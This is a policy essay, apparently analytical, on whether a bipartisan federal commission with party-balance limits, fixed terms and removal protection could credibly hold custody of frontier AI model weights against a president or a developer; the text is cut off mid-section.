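# Bipartisan Commissions and Removal Protections as Safeguards for Custody of Frontier AI

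## What shared custody of frontier AI means and whom it must restrain

In United States federal law, a bipartisan commission is a body of several members, usually five, who decide by vote and cannot all belong to the same party. Congress has created such bodies since the 1880s for work it did not want to leave to a single official, such as licensing nuclear reactors, policing securities markets and enforcing campaign-finance law. Members normally serve fixed terms. For most of a century, many of them had removal protection, meaning the president could fire them only for a stated reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026 and kept it for the Federal Reserve on the same day.

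A newer question is whether a commission of this kind could take custody of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Such a custody body would hold the systems so that neither the company that built them nor the government could use them on its own. The United States has no such body. Whether one could work depends partly on what it would hold, who holds it in late 2026, and how much control the government already has.

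### Model weights and who holds them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) together are the entire working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back.

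An ordinary customer gets much less than that. The customer sends questions over the internet to a data center and receives answers, but the weights stay in the data center. The company can therefore cut off a customer at once, but it can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights. Export law may also treat the two kinds of access differently. A piece in the Harvard Law Review argues that handing over weights is probably a "release" of technology, while letting a foreigner put questions to the model probably is not. However, securing the weights would not prevent distillation, in which someone sends a model a massive number of questions and trains a second model on the answers.

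The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in frontier AI, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A developer that keeps its weights private decides who gets which version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work must apply to Anthropic.

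Some developers publish their models' weights, which leaves nothing to keep in custody. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, reports that open models were closing in on the frontier in tests of hacking skill, though closed models still had the most advanced abilities to exploit software flaws. Custody of a model is therefore useful only while that model is ahead of the ones anyone can download. That lead probably lasts months or a few years, so a custody body would have to keep taking in new systems to stay relevant.

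### What the government can already see and stop

Federal access to unreleased models began as a voluntary arrangement. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024. Pressure for a stronger arrangement grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, a skill that hackers could use in attacks.

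President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defense of government networks, uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order describes all this as voluntary and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

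That wording was out of date within two weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two new models, the second of them for a small group of cyberdefenders "in collaboration with the US government". On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the administration let Mythos 5 return for a small group while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 government-approved customers. It received clearance for a broad launch in July.

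Government bodies also use the models themselves:

- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian networks, had full access to an early version of Mythos by mid-June, before the White House had set clear parameters for using it, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.
- The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, a report that The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses.
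- Agencies could use GPT-5.6 for government work from August, as described by Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

The NSA wanted broader access, according to a headline that same month: *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret on 10 September, as did Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, on 13 October. Outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers. On 4 October, Trump announced a White House task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The chairman's role is significant because Congress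 designed the commission to stand at some distance from the White House.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the more left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees. The government's legal position is much weaker than that label suggests. Just Security, a legal forum, points out that the order invokes no statute that would authorize compulsory licensing, and courts would quickly block a permit system that lacked such backing. The legal basis for the June letter also looks weak, because using a model is not obviously the same as exporting it. But a company has to be willing to sue, and RUSI observes that a firm negotiating alone, with contracts to win and penalties to fear, has little leverage to refuse. The de facto label seems to describe accurately how companies behaved in June, whatever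 a court might eventually decide.

Access to a model and a veto over its release both fall short of custody. No public evidence shows that the government holds weights it could run against the developer's wishes. The distinction may be less clear than it looks, because Claude has run on classified networks and the August framework is secret.

### Theft, seizure and insiders

The first argument for closer government involvement is the threat of foreign espionage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a RAND Corporation study's finding that companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. This is plausible, because a foreign intelligence service can recruit employees, tamper with suppliers and keep trying for years, and a private firm has no counterintelligence service of its own.

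A state can use the same measures that protect model weights to take them. If it supplies the guards, the secure building and the security clearances, it decides who goes in. It also has legal tools. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the executive branch compel companies to accept national defense contracts, and that a literal reading might let it monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training. Whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

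Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gives some idea of what a government might want to do with control over frontier AI. The company accepted lawful national-security work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a national security risk, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued, as O'Brien recounts. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as a contest over who defines acceptable use, and expects the state's position to harden as models become indispensable. Partisan abuse is another worry. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee for early access before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. That hypothetical comes from a group hostile to Trump, but the James Madison Institute, on the other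 side of politics, similarly predicts that a choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

Keeping the government out altogether leaves the weights with a small number of executives and engineers, who have the newest model before anyone else. Anthropic mentions, as a selling point, that its engineers used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Early access would also help an insider who wanted to break into a rival's systems or quietly weaken the company's own controls. Hastings-Woodhouse lists misuse by developers among the dangers before a model's release, and recommends planning for "internal power grabs". She is writing about a government-run project, which suggests that insider misuse is a risk whoever holds the weights.

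Government pressure on the labs is publicly documented, while the fear of abuse by lab insiders rests more on reasoning about opportunity and secrecy. Secrecy would also make early abuses hard to detect, however. Taking control from one side and giving it all to the other would reduce one danger but worsen the other, which is the main argument for a third party.

### Regulating, advising and holding

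Proposals for overseeing AI often fail to distinguish three jobs. A regulator makes rules for developers and punishes violations. The European Union's AI Office, for example, has statutory power to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. An adviser tests, reports and recommends, as CAISI does. A custodian holds the systems or the keys to them.

Advisers, regulators and custodians differ in how well they can restrain someone powerful who wants to go ahead anyway. A company or a president can ignore an adviser, and a company can break a regulator's rule and fight the fine afterwards. To go ahead without a custodian's consent, they would have to obtain something the custodian holds. When a regulator's members split evenly on whether to forbid a release, the release normally proceeds, whereas an evenly split custodian does not hand over what it holds.

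A custodian might hold only the key to a model's encrypted weights. Engineers can divide that key into five shares, any three of which rebuild it. Three would then be the release threshold, the number of votes needed to let anyone use the model. This arrangement suits a model that is waiting for release or that a company has withdrawn. It works much less well for a model in daily service, because the chips running the model need the weights in usable form, and whoever operates those chips may be able to copy them. For such a model, the custodian would need control over the data center, or hardware that keeps the weights hidden from its own operator.

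The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes comes close to custody. Congress would give the board's technical experts binding authority to approve or reject training new models and expanding what existing ones may do. But the board would sit inside a project that the government already controls, so it could restrain the project's managers more easily than the president.

### How members get their seats

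Most of the difficulty comes from how members of federal bodies are appointed. Under Article II of the Constitution, the president nominates senior officials. A Senate committee usually questions the nominee, and the full Senate then confirms or rejects them by majority vote. The Senate cannot choose a nominee itself or make the president nominate anybody. On most commissions, the president also picks the chair from among the members and can later pick a different one without asking the Senate. This matters because the chair typically controls the staff and the agenda.

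The president and Senate fill the top posts in both departments and commissions, but a department has a single head. The secretary sits in the Cabinet and serves at will, so the president can fire the secretary at any time for any reason. A department also has a single chain of command, so Lutnick's letter of 12 June needed no colleague's vote. A commission needs a majority before it can act, and the president has to win over or replace several people to change the result.

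Congress has used three safeguards to make that harder:

1. A party-balance requirement limits how many members may belong to one party, often three of five.
2. Fixed terms, usually staggered so that they end in different years, keep a new president from filling every seat at once.
3. For-cause removal allows the president to fire a member only for stated reasons, often inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

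### A test of credibility

For a custody body, these rules are meant to create a credible commitment, which is a promise others can rely on because whoever made it cannot easily break it later. A lab that hands over its weights needs to believe that the body will not pass them to the White House on request, and the public needs to believe that it will not return them to the lab on request. The president is harder to refuse than the lab because the president appoints the body's members. The body should therefore be judged by whether it can refuse the president, how long it can do so, and how much the president would lose by overriding it.

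The answer will usually be a matter of degree. A refusal might last an afternoon, until dismissal notices go out, or years, until enough terms expire. Trying to override it might bring a week of bad press, a lost confirmation vote or defeat in court. Delay alone is useful if the locked model soon stops being exceptional, or if Congress and the courts use the time to step in.

The Anthropic episode is a baseline for judging a commission. With one confidential letter, sent without warning, the administration took two frontier models away from every user in the world. Security experts and members of Congress criticized the move, and a legal-technology company sued over it on 23 June, but Fable 5 was still offline three days later. A commission improves on this only if getting past it takes longer or brings worse consequences. Those consequences have to be severe, since a president who believes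 that a model could decide a war or an election will put up with a good deal to get it.

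## Limits on how many seats one party may hold

Congress has limited how many commissioners may come from one party since at least 1882, when it created a five-member body to enforce a ban on voting by polygamists in Utah and allowed no more than three members from the same party. In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) trace the practice from that body and count at least forty others that Congress set up with such a limit in the last hundred years. The lawmakers of the 1880s said little about their reasons. The appeal for a body with custody of frontier AI is fairly obvious, because a president who wanted to use a model for partisan ends would have to deal with commissioners who had no wish to help. It is less obvious that a party limit puts such people on a commission, or that they can stop anything once they are there.

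### What the usual clause leaves open

The typical clause provides that no more than three of a commission's five members "shall be members of the same political party". Amar, in *Joining the Party*, finds this wording in the laws governing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, among others. A few statutes use slightly different wording. The law on the Consumer Product Safety Commission limits members "affiliated with" one party, and the law on the Federal Maritime Commission limits those "appointed from" one party.

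All of these clauses cap the seats one party may hold without reserving any for the other. In *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*, Kelliher (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, points out that the statutes mention neither party, although Washington insiders talk about "Republican seats" and "Democrat seats". Kelliher describes several ways around the limit. Once three seats have gone to the president's party, the president can give the other two to independents, Libertarians or Greens. The president can also pick a lifelong party colleague who has just left the party, which Kelliher calls a "midnight conversion". Most simply, the president can leave the seats empty, because nothing requires a president to nominate anyone. Kelliher doubts that Congress could force nominations, since such a law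 would have to survive both a veto and the courts.

The statutes also fail to define party membership. *Paved in Good Intentions*, in the Virginia Law Review, observes that a court could look at voter registration, past votes or many other signs, most of which a would-be commissioner can easily change. President George W. Bush's administration took advantage of this in 2004 at the Commission on Civil Rights, an eight-member advisory body on which no party may hold more than four seats. Two Republican members re-registered as independents, and Bush then appointed two more Republicans, for a total of six members who were or had recently been Republicans. The Justice Department approved, reasoning that only the other members' affiliation on the day of the new appointment mattered. The "appointed from" wording would probably have prevented this, because both members who re-registered had been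 Republicans when they joined. It would not stop someone from changing affiliation before being nominated.

Presidents rarely evaded these limits by appointing friendly independents to the commissions that hold real power. Feinstein and Hemel examined 216 appointments between 1979 and 2014 to seats that the president's own party could not fill, and found only seven independents. Three of the seven were former aides to Republican senators and were appointed by Democratic presidents, so they were hardly the president's allies.

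### Confirmation in pairs

A Senate custom supplemented the statutory limits. Senators often considered commission nominees in pairs, one from each party, which gave each side a reason to confirm the other's candidate. The Senate confirmed roughly 90% of Federal Election Commission members this way through 2020, according to Piper's *Dismantling Independence*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. The practice spread as the parties became more polarized. Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, cite a calculation by the legal scholar Daniel Ho that 24% of commission nominees went through in such batches before 1980 and 48% afterwards.

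Senators enforced the custom by holding up other business. Senate Republicans delayed confirming Richard Holbrooke, President Bill Clinton's choice for ambassador to the United Nations, until they had secured the nomination of a Republican, Brad Smith, to the Federal Election Commission. Party leaders in the Senate also sent presidents lists of names, but these were only advice, because the Supreme Court held in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that Congress cannot appoint such commissioners. Pairing was therefore about as close as the opposition could get to choosing its own members.

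The custom lost much of its force in November 2013, when the Senate stopped requiring 60 votes to end debate on these nominees. A president whose party holds a bare majority can now fill seats without offering the minority anything. Trump still followed the custom in his first term. In 2017 he nominated a Republican lawyer and a Democratic Senate aide to the energy commission together, according to Feinstein and Hemel in *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)*. He dropped the custom in his second term. Kelliher expects pairing to return only when the opposition controls the Senate and can refuse the president's candidates until he nominates the opposition's as well. A custody body that relied on the custom would therefore be weakest when one party held both the White House and the Senate, which is also when Congress would be least inclined to object to misuse of the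 models.

### The evenly split Federal Election Commission

The usual limit of three seats out of five does not give the opposition a veto. If three votes are enough to release a model, the three members from the president's party can release it over the objections of the other two. By contrast, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign-finance law, has six members, with no more than three from one party. It needs four votes to act on an enforcement case or issue an advisory opinion, so one party's members cannot do either on their own.

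Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* explains that the parties agreed to this arrangement because neither would have accepted a regulator of campaign money that the other could direct from the White House. The arrangement led to frequent deadlock in the cases that mattered most to either side, and campaign-finance reformers have complained about it for years. Deadlock at a custody body keeps the model locked, so the design suits custody better than enforcement. However, the same four-vote rule could keep a model out of use when there was a good reason to run it, for example to repair a flaw that hackers had already found.

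No statute ever protected members of the Federal Election Commission from dismissal, but custom did until Trump became the first president to fire one from the opposing party. He fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had served for 23 years, 18 of them after her term had expired. She called the firing illegal but did not challenge it in court. When the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, allowing presidents to fire FTC members at will, the election commission did not have enough members to act.

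Weintraub's case shows that a president can easily disable an evenly split commission, but forcing it to act is much harder. Firing opponents only subtracts votes, so a president who needs a fourth vote has to persuade a member from outside the party or win Senate confirmation for an independent or someone who has switched parties. A custody body could copy this protection by setting its release threshold above the number of seats one party may hold, such as four votes on a body with five or six seats. The threshold would have to be a fixed number, because a majority of sitting members requires fewer votes as seats empty.

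However, a president can gain votes by threatening to dismiss members, even where actually dismissing them would gain none. Kelliher suggests that a president might keep a few opposition members so that a commission can function, and that those members might become accommodating in order to stay. A four-vote threshold would not help if the fourth voter feared dismissal.

### Whom presidents appoint to the other side's seats

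Scholars and senators long suspected that presidents filled the seats their own party could not hold with friends who carried the other party's label. A 1976 report for a Senate committee concluded that presidents of both parties had failed to pick "bona fide, honest-to-God" opponents for those seats. One of Richard Nixon's Democratic appointees to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

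Feinstein and Hemel tested the suspicion with data on campaign donations. They collected the names of 722 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 party-balanced agencies between 1979 and 2014, and found usable donation records for 578 of them. A database built by the political scientist Adam Bonica gives each donor a score from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), based on which candidates the person supported and who else supported them. The average donor scores 0, and the standard deviation is 1. Feinstein and Hemel then compared each president's appointees from the president's own party with those from outside it:

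| President | Average score, own party | Average score, other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H.W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–14 only) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Ronald Reagan appointed were centrists on average, but those George W. Bush appointed were about as liberal as the Democrats appointed by Democratic presidents. The gap more than doubled over the period. Carter's figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 20 people, but the rise from Reagan to Obama would be hard to explain by chance.

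A comparison with other senior posts supports the idea that the limits contributed to this. Under Reagan, appointees to party-balanced agencies had about the same range of scores as officials not covered by a party rule. Under Barack Obama, the balanced agencies had a cluster of liberals and a slightly smaller cluster of conservatives, while other senior officials still clustered around Obama's position.

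Donations are an imperfect measure of belief, because someone hoping for a Republican seat might give to Republicans just to look loyal. Feinstein and Hemel checked for this at the FCC by comparing donations in the eight years before and after appointment. Commissioners did not shift towards the president who had chosen them, which they would be expected to do if they had been hiding their real views. A third of the FCC appointees had also given to both parties, which someone trying to look loyal to one party would be unlikely to do.

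Scholars disagree about why the limits began to matter. Devins and Lewis credit opposition senators, who used delays and package deals to make presidents choose genuine partisans from the other party. Feinstein and Hemel think presidents ran out of alternatives because liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats with the right expertise became scarce. If senators were responsible, presidents should have chosen members of the other party closer to their own views whenever the Senate opposition was weak, but they did not. In the year after the Senate dropped its 60-vote requirement, Obama's Republican appointees were 0.18 points more conservative than those in the year before. Across all 216 appointments, the ideological gap between president and appointee grew by about 0.04 points a year, and a stronger Senate opposition was associated with a slightly smaller gap.

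The shortage explanation seems to fit the data better, but it is less reassuring for anyone designing a custody body, because a shortage of qualified sympathizers constrains only a president who wants qualified people. Kelliher expects loyalty to become the main requirement for commissioners now that presidents can fire them, and a president who ignores expertise can easily find a friendly independent. Both explanations also assume that the president fills the seat, though Feinstein and Hemel warned that a president could tilt a commission by appointing party colleagues quickly and delaying other appointments.

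### How party affects votes and control

The evidence suggests that commissioners' party affiliation still influences their decisions in office, so partisan donations matter. In 1964 the political scientists Stuart Nagel and Martin Lubin compared decisions at seven commissions in 1936, 1946 and 1956, counting those that favored consumers, workers or small firms as liberal. Feinstein and Hemel report that, in these results, 64% of Democrats appointed by Republican presidents were more liberal than their agency's average, compared with 33% of Republicans appointed by Republicans. The coding was crude, and the kinds of cases that reach a commission may change with its membership.

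Ho's 2007 study of the FCC avoided the first of these problems by using a statistical model that places commissioners on a scale according to how often they vote together, so nobody has to decide in advance which outcome is liberal. A commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even among commissioners appointed by presidents of the same party. The most conservative commissioner in the data was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Reagan and the two Bushes.

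The FCC may be a poor guide to other agencies. Its members wrote an average of 172 dissents and separate concurrences each, against six at the SEC and three at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC* reports that even at the FCC most votes used to be unanimous, although party-line splits became more common under Tom Wheeler, Obama's second chairman. The nuclear commission's work is probably closer to what a custody body would do. The commission's few dissents could mean that technical questions do not divide the parties, or that members settle their differences before they vote. But a decision to give a frontier model to the military, or to a campaign's favored contractor, would be much more divisive than a typical licensing decision.

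Commissioners who are loyal to their party also give a president a more reliable majority. Devins and Lewis measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain control of twelve commissions. A president who succeeded someone from the other party needed 13 to 14 months on average to get a majority from their own party, and presidents in general needed 26 months to appoint a majority personally. Opposition members slowed the process by staying until about four months before their terms ended after the White House changed parties, while members of the new president's party left about eleven months early. But Devins and Lewis argue that once the president's party had a majority, polarization gave the president more influence over the commission than earlier presidents had.

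The party limit shortens the time a new president needs to gain a majority on a commission. Feinstein and Hemel give the example of an SEC without the limit, where Obama could have filled all five seats with Democrats. Trump, replacing one member each June, would then have had no Republican majority until June 2019. With the limit, Trump inherited at most three Democrats and needed to replace only one. So a party limit stops a president from filling every seat with members of one party, but it helps the next president take over the commission. This is another reason for a custody body to require more votes than one party can hold.

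### What an outvoted member can do

Even without a veto, opposition members can dissent, ask questions and warn outsiders. *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, describes how this works. Agencies have to explain their decisions and answer objections raised before them, or a court may overturn the result. A dissent therefore gives anyone challenging a decision in court a list of its weak points, and the majority may change the decision to avoid a dissent. Opposition members can also demand analysis from the agency's staff and pass what they learn to Congress. Public Knowledge contrasts the FCC, where the Democrat Anna Gomez publicly criticized pressure on broadcasters, with the FTC, where no Democrat was left to draw attention to similar conduct.

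An opposition member may also change what the majority wants. People who deliberate only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that mixed membership could counter this on commissions. Similarly, studies of federal appeals courts have found that judges appointed by presidents of either party vote less predictably along political lines when a panel includes someone from the other side. Feinstein and Hemel acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether commissioners behave like judges. Their data cover who sits on commissions but not the quality of their decisions.

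The minority member's warning might fail in several ways. The majority can withhold information from the member, and Congress can ignore the warning. The member may also feel some loyalty to the president who appointed them. Supreme Court justices apparently do, since they side with the government more often while the president who appointed them is still in office.

Secrecy and speed would make it harder for a dissenting member of a custody body to warn outsiders. Much of the body's work would be classified, so a dissenter might be unable to publish anything and would need a legal right to inform particular members of Congress. The warning would also have to come before the weights were released, because a court cannot recover copied weights the way it can overturn a bad broadcasting rule two years later. An outvoted member would be most useful if the law required a delay between the vote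 and the release, during which Congress or a court could respond.

### One-party commissions in 2026

Piper counted 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, 23 of which had some kind of party-balance requirement. By early 2026, nine of those 23 had no opposition members, including the FTC, the SEC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The administration had dismissed most of the Democratic members and then declined to nominate replacements. Since Trump's return to office, the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans to such bodies and no Democrats.

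All of this was possible within the party limit. The usual clause allows a commission with three Republicans and two empty seats, or one with a single Republican. Piper's figures show that a president defeated the safeguard while obeying its wording, and they support Kelliher's view that vacancies are a more practical way around the limit than converts.

Piper's count predates the Slaughter ruling, which removed the main legal obstacle to further dismissals. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) concluded on the day of the decision that the ruling effectively ended the requirement that the FTC be bipartisan. Kelliher noted soon afterwards that the five-seat Commodity Futures Trading Commission had had only one member for more than a year. Gomez was still on the FCC, and Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers”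 of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC* predicted that Trump would keep her, because the FCC needs three members to adopt the major rule changes its chairman wanted and would have had only two without her. If that is right, the quorum rule protected her seat more than the party limit did.

Congress could have resisted by refusing to confirm Republicans until Democrats were nominated alongside them, but it did not. In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, Devins blames lawmakers as well as presidents and the Court, arguing that lawmakers gave in to presidential initiatives and failed to defend their own powers. In 2008, by contrast, he and Lewis found that limits on appointment and removal still worked because opposition senators fought for them.

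### The dispute over whether the limits are constitutional

The Justice Department argued as early as 1989 that party limits are unconstitutional, because the only check the Constitution allows on the president's choice of senior officials is the Senate's consent. Congress paid little attention to this argument. Krotoszynski et al.'s *Partisan balance requirements in the age of new formalism* counts about 950 bills since 1989 that proposed new bodies with a mandatory party split.

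In 2015, Krotoszynski and co-authors themselves made a narrower objection, arguing that Congress goes too far when it both makes the president appoint political opponents and stops the president from firing them. They relied on a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of job protection for members of an accounting board, and reasoned that features lawful separately can be unlawful together. Feinstein and Hemel reply that the combination burdens the president less than it seems to, because a party limit helps a new president reach a majority on a commission sooner.

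Krotoszynski and co-authors also accepted that a party limit would be much easier to defend if Congress did not protect opponents from removal. Slaughter has roughly created that situation at the FTC and similar agencies. By their reasoning, losing removal protection makes the remaining party limit safer in court but also less useful, because the president can dismiss anyone it brings in.

Sharfman and Morgan take a much harder line in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*. They argued before *Slaughter* that if Congress cannot restrict whom the president fires, because all executive power belongs to the president, it cannot restrict whom the president hires either. In their view, Trump could nominate two more Republicans to the SEC to make a commission of five, and the only real obstacle would be Senate confirmation.

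Spitalnick, in *Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium*, answers that appointment and removal are different powers. The Constitution does not explicitly address removal, but it expressly divides appointments between the president and the Senate. Congress has also set qualifications for office from the beginning. The first Congress required the attorney general to be "learned in the law", and later ones required the head of the federal disaster agency to have relevant experience. Spitalnick sees party balance as one more qualification, which defines the office without preventing the president from carrying out a program. He also pointed out that the removal cases were still at a preliminary stage. That point no longer holds after Slaughter, but the decision leaves the distinction between appointment and removal intact.

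Spitalnick probably has the stronger argument on the constitutional text, but his analogy to the rule that the attorney general must be a lawyer is weaker. That rule excludes people who might do the job badly, whereas a party limit excludes people because they are likely to agree with the president. A court that puts great weight on presidential control could uphold the lawyer requirement and strike down the party limit. Executive Functions notes that in Slaughter the Court refused to treat agencies differently because they were "balanced along partisan lines". The Court was discussing dismissal, but its refusal suggests little sympathy for party balance as a reason to limit the president.

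Kelliher finds the theory of strong presidential control attractive in principle, but he thinks the ruling will damage commissions and invite challenges to party limits. He expects the first tests to involve professional qualifications. Trump has appointed people without the required qualifications to two bodies that oversee architecture and planning in Washington. If courts strike down those requirements, they could strike down party limits next.

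Courts have so far avoided the question. In 1993 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the Federal Election Commission's party limit because nobody could show that the president would have chosen different members without it, and another did much the same in 1999. Enforcing a limit in court would be as difficult as challenging one. Sharfman and Morgan point out that a disappointed Democrat has no right to a nomination, and that a company under investigation could hardly prove that five Republicans treated it worse than three Republicans and two Democrats would have. A developer that gave its weights to a custody body on the condition that the board stayed balanced might have a better case if a one-party board then released them, but a favorable judgment would come too late to recover the model.

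## Fixed terms, vacancies and quorum rules

A party limit matters only when a president has a seat to fill, and Congress has used fixed terms to control how often seats open. If a commission has *n* seats and staggered terms of *T* years, a seat opens about every *T / n* years. A president who starts with no allies on the commission and needs *m* seats for a majority must wait about *m × T / n* years for enough terms to end.

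| Commission | Seats (*n*) | Term in years (*T*) | Majority (*m*) | Years to open a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 | 4 | 4 × 14 / 7 = 8 |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 × 7 / 5 = 4.2 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 × 5 / 5 = 3 |

These are the longest waits if the terms are evenly spaced. A president who takes office just before a term ends waits one interval less, which is six years at the Federal Reserve, 2.8 at the FTC and two at the nuclear commission. Expiring terms alone could therefore open a majority of seats to a one-term president at the nuclear commission, but not at the Federal Reserve. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which recalls dangerous goods, has the same number of seats and the same term length as the FTC. Lawyers for three of its members argued that this structure gives each president "the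 opportunity to influence, but not control" the agency, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire 3 Democratic consumer product safety commissioners* (Sherman, 2025).

A custody body could have a longer delay, because *m* would be its release threshold rather than a bare majority. With seven seats, 14-year terms and a threshold of five votes, enough seats would open through expiry alone only after ten years. Three years might be plenty, given how quickly a frontier model loses its lead. But the delay holds only if seats open mainly because terms expire, and on real commissions they often open for other reasons.

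### Why presidents usually get there sooner

Many commissioners leave early. Kelliher, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, puts normal turnover on a five-member commission at about one member a year. At that rate, a majority of FTC seats would open in three years instead of 4.2. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026), a study of 76 federal commissions, notes that members often resign by custom when the other party wins the White House. It also cites research showing that commissioners other than the chair serve for less time than they used to.

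A new president also usually has some allies on the commission already. If *k* members belong to the president's party, the wait falls to (*m* − *k*) × *T / n*. On a five-member commission with the usual party limit, *k* is normally two when the White House changes parties, so one vacancy is enough to give the president's party a majority. That takes up to 1.4 years at the FTC and one year at the nuclear commission, in line with the average of just over a year that Devins and Lewis measured. Presidents needed 26 months to appoint a majority personally, which is still faster than expiring terms would allow on most of these commissions.

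The president's choice of chair can take effect even sooner, because promoting a sitting member requires no vacancy. A new chair who controls the staff and the agenda can stall a project on the first day, even if starting a new one requires votes the president doesn't yet have. At a custody body, a chair friendly to the president could not release a model alone, but might still choose the guards and engineers and decide how much the other members learn about the model. That would make it easier to win the missing votes or arrange a quiet leak.

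Congress has limited the chair's power at a few agencies. A new chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, needs Senate confirmation, and the old chair may stay on as an ordinary member. The International Trade Commission's chair and vice chair serve two-year terms and must come from different parties. At the FTC, a 1961 reorganization allowed the commission to delegate work to individuals, but let a majority less one (two members out of five) bring any delegated decision back to the full commission. This rule would be useful at a commission with custody of frontier AI, where a decision about who may enter a server room could matter as much as a formal vote.

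### Staying on after a term ends

At some commissions, a member whose term has expired can stay on as a holdover until a successor arrives or a time limit runs out. Bednar and Phillips found holdover provisions in the laws governing 58 of the 76 commissions they studied. Of these, 33 let members stay indefinitely and 25 set a limit. CPSC members, for example, may stay for one extra year, while members of the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, have to leave when their terms end.

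Holdovers protect a commission against a president who nominates nobody. If the president made no nominations, a custody body with five seats, staggered five-year terms, no holdovers and a three-member quorum would fall to two members within three years and be unable to act. Letting members stay until they are replaced, however long that takes, would keep it running.

Holdover provisions also make members less secure. A member on an expired term can lose the seat whenever the president and Senate agree on a successor, and a president can leave a favored member in place for years without another confirmation vote. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites, has a narrower rule. Its members normally leave when their terms end, but a member whose departure would leave too few people to act may stay as long as needed. This seems a better model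 for a custody body, since it allows holdovers only to keep the body able to act.

Holdover rules cannot force members to stay after their terms end. Raymond Limon of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, retired on the last day of his term in February 2025, although he could have served for another year.

### What at-will removal does to the delay

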